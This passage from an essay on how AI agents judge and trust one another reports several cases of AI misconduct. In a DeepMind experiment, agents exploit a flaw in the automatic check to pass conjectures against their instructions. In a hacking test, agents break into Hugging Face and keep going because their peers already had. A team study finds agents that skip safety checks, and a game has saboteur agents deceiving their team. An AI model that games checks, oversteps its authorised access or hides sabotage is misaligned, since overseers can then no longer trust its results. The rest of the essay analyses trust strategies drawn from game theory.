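Google DeepMind's researchers saw agents judge one another in an experiment that they had not designed to test this. They set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a different mathematical persona. They could post on a public board, message one another and study a shared library, to which the system added every solution that passed an automatic check. Their instructions forbade them to bypass this check.

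In the first hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems without cheating. Then one agent found a flaw in the check that let it change a conjecture's meaning without changing its text. The library published accepted solutions, so the trick was soon available to every agent, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. In total, 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited others' work, boycotted the cheaters or filed complaints.

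Some agents could recognise misconduct that the official check had missed, and were willing to act on it. They had good evidence because they could read the cheats' solutions in the library, but this open access also spread the cheating. The newsletter Import AI (2026) points out that the agents who opposed the cheats lacked the tools to stop them. Better judgement would not have helped much, because these agents could already identify the cheats but could not remove their work.

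If no agent both cheated and objected, about 60% did neither. Some may never have noticed the cheating, and others may have noticed it and carried on working. This was a single run with one model, so it shows that agents can detect and oppose cheating by their peers, but not how often they would.

In another incident, agents seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion from their peers' misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it, and there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop it. The foundation suggests they stayed silent because the agents who met on the shared message board were not a fair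 sample, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. In DeepMind's experiment, every agent had access to the message board, including those with no interest in cheating.

### Leaving the checking to others

Even an agent that could spot another agent's mistake may not look for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied software and consulting tasks on which teams of agents acted less safely than single agents, and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored the problems they found or passed them on.

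Several checkers can be worse than one if each relies on the others. Suppose an agent working alone checks a risky step 90% of the time, but each member of a team of five checks only 20% of the time because it expects the others to. The chance that at least one of them checks is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To match the single agent, each member would have to check 37% of the time. An agent that expects a colleague to check is making a judgement about that colleague, and in this example the judgement is wrong 80% of the time.

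Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve the problem, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification helped. Anthropic divided the work in a similar way when it had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

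### Do simple games predict conduct at work?

Even if the results from games are correct, they may not show how well agents judge one another at work. In a game, the instructions list the payoffs, the agent has two or three options, and it knows that the other player's conduct matters. At work, it first has to notice that it is relying on someone. Familiarity may also improve the scores in games. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in the models' training text.

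Evidence about privacy supports the sceptic. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a simulated social network on which thousands of agents interacted over a simulated month. Agents violated privacy more often in these longer exchanges than in tests with a single question and answer, so an evaluator who relied on the short tests would have thought them more discreet than they were.

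Games are useful mainly because the experimenter knows the partner's true disposition. Jung and colleagues wrote the extortionist's program, so they could tell whether a model had treated an exploiter as a friend. In the credential experiment, it is unclear whether agents misjudged their peers. Games also make it easy to change one thing at a time, such as the single sentence that altered Qwen's play.

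Some tests give agents realistic work while the evaluator knows which of them are acting deceptively. In AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, agents with their own computers developed a video game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 had to smuggle references to eggs into the game that day without being caught. The others could call as many as four meetings a day and vote out a suspect, who might be innocent. GPT-5.1, a saboteur on the first day, planned to write the team's procedure for finding eggs, which would have made it easier to insert one later. A test with fixed moves would not have allowed this. Because the die determines who is guilty, an evaluator can count both missed saboteurs and false accusations.

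Games are therefore useful for revealing and explaining a weakness, but they don't show how often it appears elsewhere. To find that out, researchers would have to score the same models in games and in real work and compare the rankings. They would need more models than most of these experiments used, because with six, even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

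### How long does a label last?

The other objection is that a model may have no stable disposition to measure. One sentence made Qwen much more discriminating. Yao and colleagues' agents played selfishly when their instructions mentioned only the current round, and adapted slowly when the instructions mentioned the total over all rounds. They reached almost the best joint result when the instructions explained how both sides could gain from low bids and included advice to match a cooperative partner and punish an exploiter. This shows that the agents could follow a cooperative plan, but not that they would have thought of one. When the instructions left out the number of rounds, their behaviour became unstable.

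In DeepMind's experiment, the agents that cheated and the agents that complained about them were all Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a client who knew only the model's name could not have told them apart. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argues more generally that making each model well behaved isn't enough, because safety will depend on the world the agents share.

But this instability has limits. The reminder that changed Qwen's behavior barely affected Llama's. The choice of model also matters. Rates in the credential experiment ranged from 0% to 68% across models, and Gray Swan's cheating rates differed between models by a similar amount. Sensitivity to framing can itself be a lasting trait, such as a tendency to cooperate with generous partners if reminded of later rounds. An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by testing a model under many different instructions and publishing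 the range of results along with the average.

A label also becomes less reliable with age, because operators replace models and rewrite instructions. Suppose that a test has shown an agent to be 95% reliable, that agents in general are 60% reliable, and that each month there is a 10% chance of a change that makes the test irrelevant. After *n* months, a client who has heard nothing new should expect a reliability of

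0.6 + 0.35 × 0.9ⁿ

| Months since the test | Chance that it still applies | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 66% | 83% |
| 6 | 53% | 79% |
| 12 | 28% | 70% |

In the earlier game, where a betrayed agent loses 10 points, the trust threshold was about 85%, so the client could rely on this label for three months before needing a new test. In the game where a betrayed agent gets nothing, the threshold was one third, and the client could trust the agent without a label.

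## How should an agent act while it is unsure?

An agent often has to deal with another before it can tell whether the other is a reciprocator or an exploiter. Comparing its estimate with the trust threshold gives the right answer only if the estimate is good. Several policies limit the damage from a bad estimate, but each also reduces the agent's gains when its estimate is good.

### Hedging against a wrong model

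In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of each round takes a point from the loser. An agent that picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose the agent thinks its opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. If it is right, always playing paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round. If the opponent in fact always plays scissors, the agent loses a point every round by playing paper.

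The agent could toss a coin before each round to choose between paper and the safe strategy. On average, this earns 0.2 per round if the model is right and loses 0.5 at worst. Both figures are half of what they would be if the agent always played paper, so the ratio of gain to loss is the same. If a wrong model means facing the worst possible opponent, either plan is worthwhile only when the probability that the model is right exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71%.

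*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a better hedge, the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. It then finds its best strategy against that combination. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a chance event only the opponent can see. In the example, for any *p* between 56% and 83%, the agent's best strategy is to play rock a third of the time and paper the other two thirds.

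| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between paper and safe | 17%, 67%, 17% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restricted Nash response | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.40 | 1 |

The restricted response does better than the coin toss on both measures. The coin toss plays scissors a sixth of the time, which loses to the rock the agent expects. The restricted response plays rock instead, which beats the scissors that would beat paper. The restricted response is worthwhile if the model is more than 56% likely to be right. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same worst-case loss scores higher against the model.

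They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that always folds loses 750 on this scale. One opponent was A60, a program with serious weaknesses.

| Strategy | Result against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted response to the same program | +582 | +7 |
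| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | +51 |

The restricted response gave up most of the winnings from A60 but no longer lost heavily to other programs. Near-equilibrium play was still better against the other seven, so hedging is useful only if the agent has some reason to believe its model.

In some games, such as matching pennies, a player has only two moves and so no third move to use as protection when it is unsure. Matching pennies has the same payoffs as the hide-and-seek game described earlier. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) compares how far a player falls short of its best possible result when its belief about the other player is correct and when it is as wrong as possible. In matching pennies, the two shortfalls always add up to at least 2 points. A player that tosses a fair coin falls short by up to 1 point in either case, while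 one that fully trusts its belief falls short by 0 when the belief is correct and by 2 when it is as wrong as possible.

A model of a stranger is also hard to build. Johanson and colleagues typically used 5 million hands of an opponent's play, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that restricted responses need many observations and sometimes fit the model too closely. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* deals with bad models by setting a loss budget and calculating how much the finished strategy could lose to a perfect opponent. In a small poker game with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent's strategies stayed within it, while a plain mix based on the same kind of model could have lost 2.04. An opponent that first displayed a weakness and then attacked the agent's response won 0.009 chips a hand on average, compared with 1.25 when the agent had no budget.

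The budget doesn't help the agent gather evidence any faster. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% took about 1,000 observations. Among 12 opponents with small, widespread weaknesses, the agent found something to exploit in only one with 800 hands and in seven with 5,000.

### Risking only what has been won

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, let the budget grow with the opponent's mistakes. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth move, "pass", that loses a point to each of the other three. If the opponent passes while the agent plays safe, the agent gains a point that no sensible opponent would have given it. The agent can then play paper for one round, because it can lose at most that point. If the opponent plays rock, the budget rises to 2 points. If the opponent plays scissors, the budget falls to zero and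 the agent returns to the safe strategy.

The agent counts only what its strategy would win on average against the opponent's move. If it also counted points won by luck, it would take risks after good luck that nothing it did after bad luck would offset, and a perfect opponent would beat it on average. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, as in hide-and-seek, none of the opponent's moves loses points on average against the safe strategy, so the agent never builds up any points to risk and can never exploit the opponent that plays rock 60% of the time.

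Jeary and Turrini tested a version of the rule in a simplified poker game with six cards. The rule raised the agent's average winnings against a random player from 0.14 to 0.27 a hand. It also reduced the agent's average loss from 0.041 to 0.035 when the opponent played at random for 100 hands and then perfectly against the agent for 900.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), only defection guarantees 1 point a round, so a perfectly safe agent never cooperates. Tit-for-tat risks falling short of that guarantee, but by at most 1 point in total, however long the game lasts. To exploit it again, a partner must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives tit-for-tat 5 points. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* extends restricted responses to games in which both players can gain. Their agent chooses a strategy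 based on its confidence in its prediction and a safety margin that reflects how much it is willing to lose.

### Forgiving accidents

Tit-for-tat limits exploitation, but two tit-for-tat players can punish each other indefinitely after one accidental defection. Generous tit-for-tat ends this retaliation by cooperating with some probability *q* after a partner defects. A higher *q* restores cooperation sooner, but if it is too high, a selfish partner will start to defect.

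There are two ways to cheat. A partner could defect once and then cooperate again. It gets 5 points in the first round and 3*q* on average in the second, when generous tit-for-tat either forgives or punishes it. Steady cooperation would have earned 6 points, so cheating doesn't pay if

5 + 3*q* < 6, that is, if *q* < 1/3

A partner could also defect in every round, for an average of 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. This is less than 3 if *q* is below one half. The first condition is stricter, so the limit is one third. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives the general formula:

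*q* = the smaller of (2*R* − *S* − *T*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

where *T* is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. In games where helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3, the same formula yields the 0.66 that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used.

With a *q* of one third, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two generous players average 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

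Forgiveness also lets a partner exploit the agent. A partner that always defects averages 2.33 points a round against generous tit-for-tat, which averages 0.67. A selfish partner with many rounds left would score more by cooperating, but one about to leave would not. The agent can also set *q* too high if it misjudges its partner's payoffs. If exploitation is worth 5.5 points to the partner instead of 5, the limit on *q* falls to one sixth. With *q* at one third, the partner can then average 6.5 points every two rounds by defecting in alternate rounds.

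An agent playing contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is at fault. It punishes an unprovoked defection, but if it defects by accident, it accepts the punishment and keeps cooperating. Suppose Alice and Bob both play this way and Alice defects by accident in round 3. Bob punishes her in round 4 while she cooperates, and both cooperate in round 5. Each gets 5 points from rounds 3 and 4, instead of the 6 they would have got if both had cooperated throughout.

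| | Tit-for-tat | Generous, *q* = 1/3 | Contrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss from one accident | 1 point a round until the next accident | 3 points on average | 2 points |
| What a constant defector gets per round in the long run | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| After one player misrecords a move | The quarrel continues | The quarrel soon ends | The quarrel continues |

Contrition fails after an observation error because each player thinks the other defected first. An exploiter can create the same confusion deliberately by receiving what Alice sent and claiming that nothing arrived. It then defects in the next round while she cooperates to make amends. If the exploiter does this every two rounds and Alice believes the claim each time, it averages 4 points a round and she averages 1.5. A contrite agent therefore needs its own record of what it did.

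The best response to accidents also depends on how other agents respond to them. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generosity is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to accidents, and contrition is even more effective when they have. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* describes an earlier simulation in which a near-copy of tit-for-tat, starting alongside 99 random strategies, spread first and was replaced much later by a generous strategy. This suggests that strictness helps while exploiters are common and generosity becomes more useful once they are rare.

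An agent could also copy its partner's rate of forgiveness, like the inferring players described earlier. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, tested such players in simulations where defection also damaged a shared resource. The players resisted many fixed strategies, but how well they did depended on which other strategies were present and how the resource recovered. An agent that copies a strict partner, however, becomes equally strict and has no more protection from accidents than tit-for-tat.

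### Starting small

An agent can also limit its losses by starting with small deals. In papers from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson modelled partners who doubt each other and raise the stakes over time. He found that two partners who both have good reason to cooperate can build a relationship if they start small enough, however suspicious they are at first.

The speed at which the stakes rise is important. Suppose an honest deal earns each side 10% of the stake, while a supplier that cheats keeps the whole stake and loses the client. An exploiter that values a point in the next deal at 0.8 points today gains by waiting if

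0.1 + 0.8*g* > 1

where *g* is the factor by which the stake grows. It therefore waits if the stake grows by more than 12.5% per deal, and cheats at once if the stake always grows more slowly than that. A more patient exploiter, which values the next deal's points at 0.88, waits if the stake grows by more than 2.3%. Both cheat once the stake stops growing. The table compares two plans that start with a stake of 1 point and stop at 64.

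| | Stake doubles each time | Stake grows by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| Deals before the full stake | 6 | 44 |
| Client's total with the impatient exploiter | −57.7 | −1 |
| Client's total with the patient exploiter | −57.7 | +1.3 |
| Client's profit from 44 deals with an honest supplier | 249.5 | 65.3 |

If the stake doubles after each deal, even the impatient exploiter doesn't cheat until the seventh. If it grows by 10%, the impatient exploiter cheats in the first deal, and the patient one takes no more than the client has already earned from it. The client adds exactly its profits to the stake, so it never risks more than its original point and its winnings. It loses this protection if it suddenly offers a much larger deal, because a patient exploiter may have been waiting for one.

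Caution also reduces earnings from honest suppliers. Over 44 deals, the slow plan earns 184 points less from an honest supplier and loses about 57 fewer to the impatient exploiter. It is better on average only if more than 76% of suppliers are impatient exploiters. If the share is lower, the client should raise the stakes faster or start with higher ones.

### Reassuring a suspicious partner

If the other side is the suspicious one, an agent can try to win its trust with a conciliatory step that a hostile agent would not take. A sacrifice alone isn't enough, because a hostile agent may have more to gain from being trusted. In the stag hunt used earlier, a peaceful agent gains 1 point if its partner starts to trust it, because both can then hunt the stag for 4 points instead of hares for 3. If a hostile agent could get 5 points by exploiting a trusting partner, it would gain 2, so it would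 be willing to give up more points than the peaceful agent to seem peaceful. A signal like the supplier's expensive offices would fail here, because it worked only when the honest supplier had more to gain.

The step has to hurt a hostile agent more than a peaceful one, usually by taking away something it needs for an attack. If the step lowers a peaceful agent's payoff by 0.5 and a hostile agent's by 2.5, only the peaceful one gains overall from taking it. Kydd argued that Soviet concessions reassured the West in this way at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. These forces would have been especially useful in an invasion.

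One step may not be enough. Suppose an observer thinks a state is 40% likely to be peaceful, and that peaceful states take such a step 80% of the time and hostile ones 20%. One step raises the probability to 73%, just below the 75% needed to cooperate in the stag hunt. A second raises it to 91%, if a hostile state would find it equally hard to take. Easily reversed steps are less convincing, because a hostile state could take them and rearm later.

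A hostile opponent may see a concession as weakness, as in Jervis's deterrence model. Each concession should therefore be large enough to be informative but small enough that the agent can survive if the other side exploits it.

### Leaving or using a third party

An agent that suspects its partner can leave instead of punishing it. This avoids a feud, but the agents available as new partners may be worse than average. Consider 80 cooperators and 20 exploiters who interact in pairs each round. Anyone who meets an exploiter leaves, and 10% of cooperator pairs break up each round for other reasons. In the long run, 16 cooperators and all 20 exploiters are looking for a partner in each round, so exploiters are 20% of the population but 56% of the available partners. An agent should therefore hesitate to leave a partner that it thinks is 50% likely to be a cooperator, because a new partner has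 only a 44% chance of being one.

A third party can make it safer to stay. In an escrow arrangement, the buyer pays an intermediary, which pays the seller once the goods arrive and otherwise refunds the buyer. In the earlier case, the buyer gets 1 point by declining, 3 if the seller delivers and −10 if it cheats, so buying without escrow is better than declining only if the seller is more than about 85% likely to deliver. With escrow and a fee of 0.2 points, the buyer gets 2.8 if the seller delivers and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the threshold falls to 10%. If the seller is more than about 98% likely to deliver, the buyer does better without escrow.

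The buyer now depends on the intermediary's honesty and judgement. If the intermediary wrongly pays one cheat in ten, the seller has to be at least 42% reliable. Escrow also works only if someone can hold the stake and check what happened. It can't undo the disclosure of a secret, for example. A seller's good conduct under escrow is weak evidence of how the seller would behave without it.

Partners can also agree on a penalty in advance, as with the contracts in *CoopEval*. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* reports simulations in which players could pay to set up an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. At most error rates, the dominant strategy was to propose an agreement, cooperate while it lasted, and respond in kind if it broke down. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* adds that the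 set-up cost matters much less when players interact repeatedly, because they pay it only once.

### Choosing a policy

The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm and on whether the agent can find another partner.

| | Other partners are available | No other partner is available |
|---|---|---|
| **False trust is costlier** | Escrow, or leaving at an early warning | Escrow, a strict loss budget and slowly rising stakes |
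| **False suspicion is costlier** | Small trials and second chances, and leaving without retaliation | Generosity after accidents, and reassurance |

A company that chooses an agent to handle its customers' medical records belongs in the top left. A leak can't be undone and other agents can do the work, so the company can reject a candidate on weak evidence. If only one agent can do the work, the company can start with harmless records and add sensitive ones slowly.

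Wrongly suspecting a partner does more harm than wrongly trusting one when a betrayal would lose little and a good partnership would earn a lot. If good partners are also hard to replace, generous tit-for-tat is sensible, especially where observation errors are common. If both sides keep reliable records, contrite tit-for-tat gives exploiters less than the generous version does and loses less while recovering from accidents. If partners are easy to replace, the agent can test several at low stakes and keep the good ones, but it should expect exploiters to be overrepresented among those available.

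The hardest cases are those in which neither side can leave and being too generous or too strict could be disastrous. Between two nuclear powers, for example, generosity could invite an attack and strictness could turn an accident into a war. The best approach in this case is to reassure the other side in small steps, while keeping enough defence to survive a betrayal and a reliable way to tell it about accidents.
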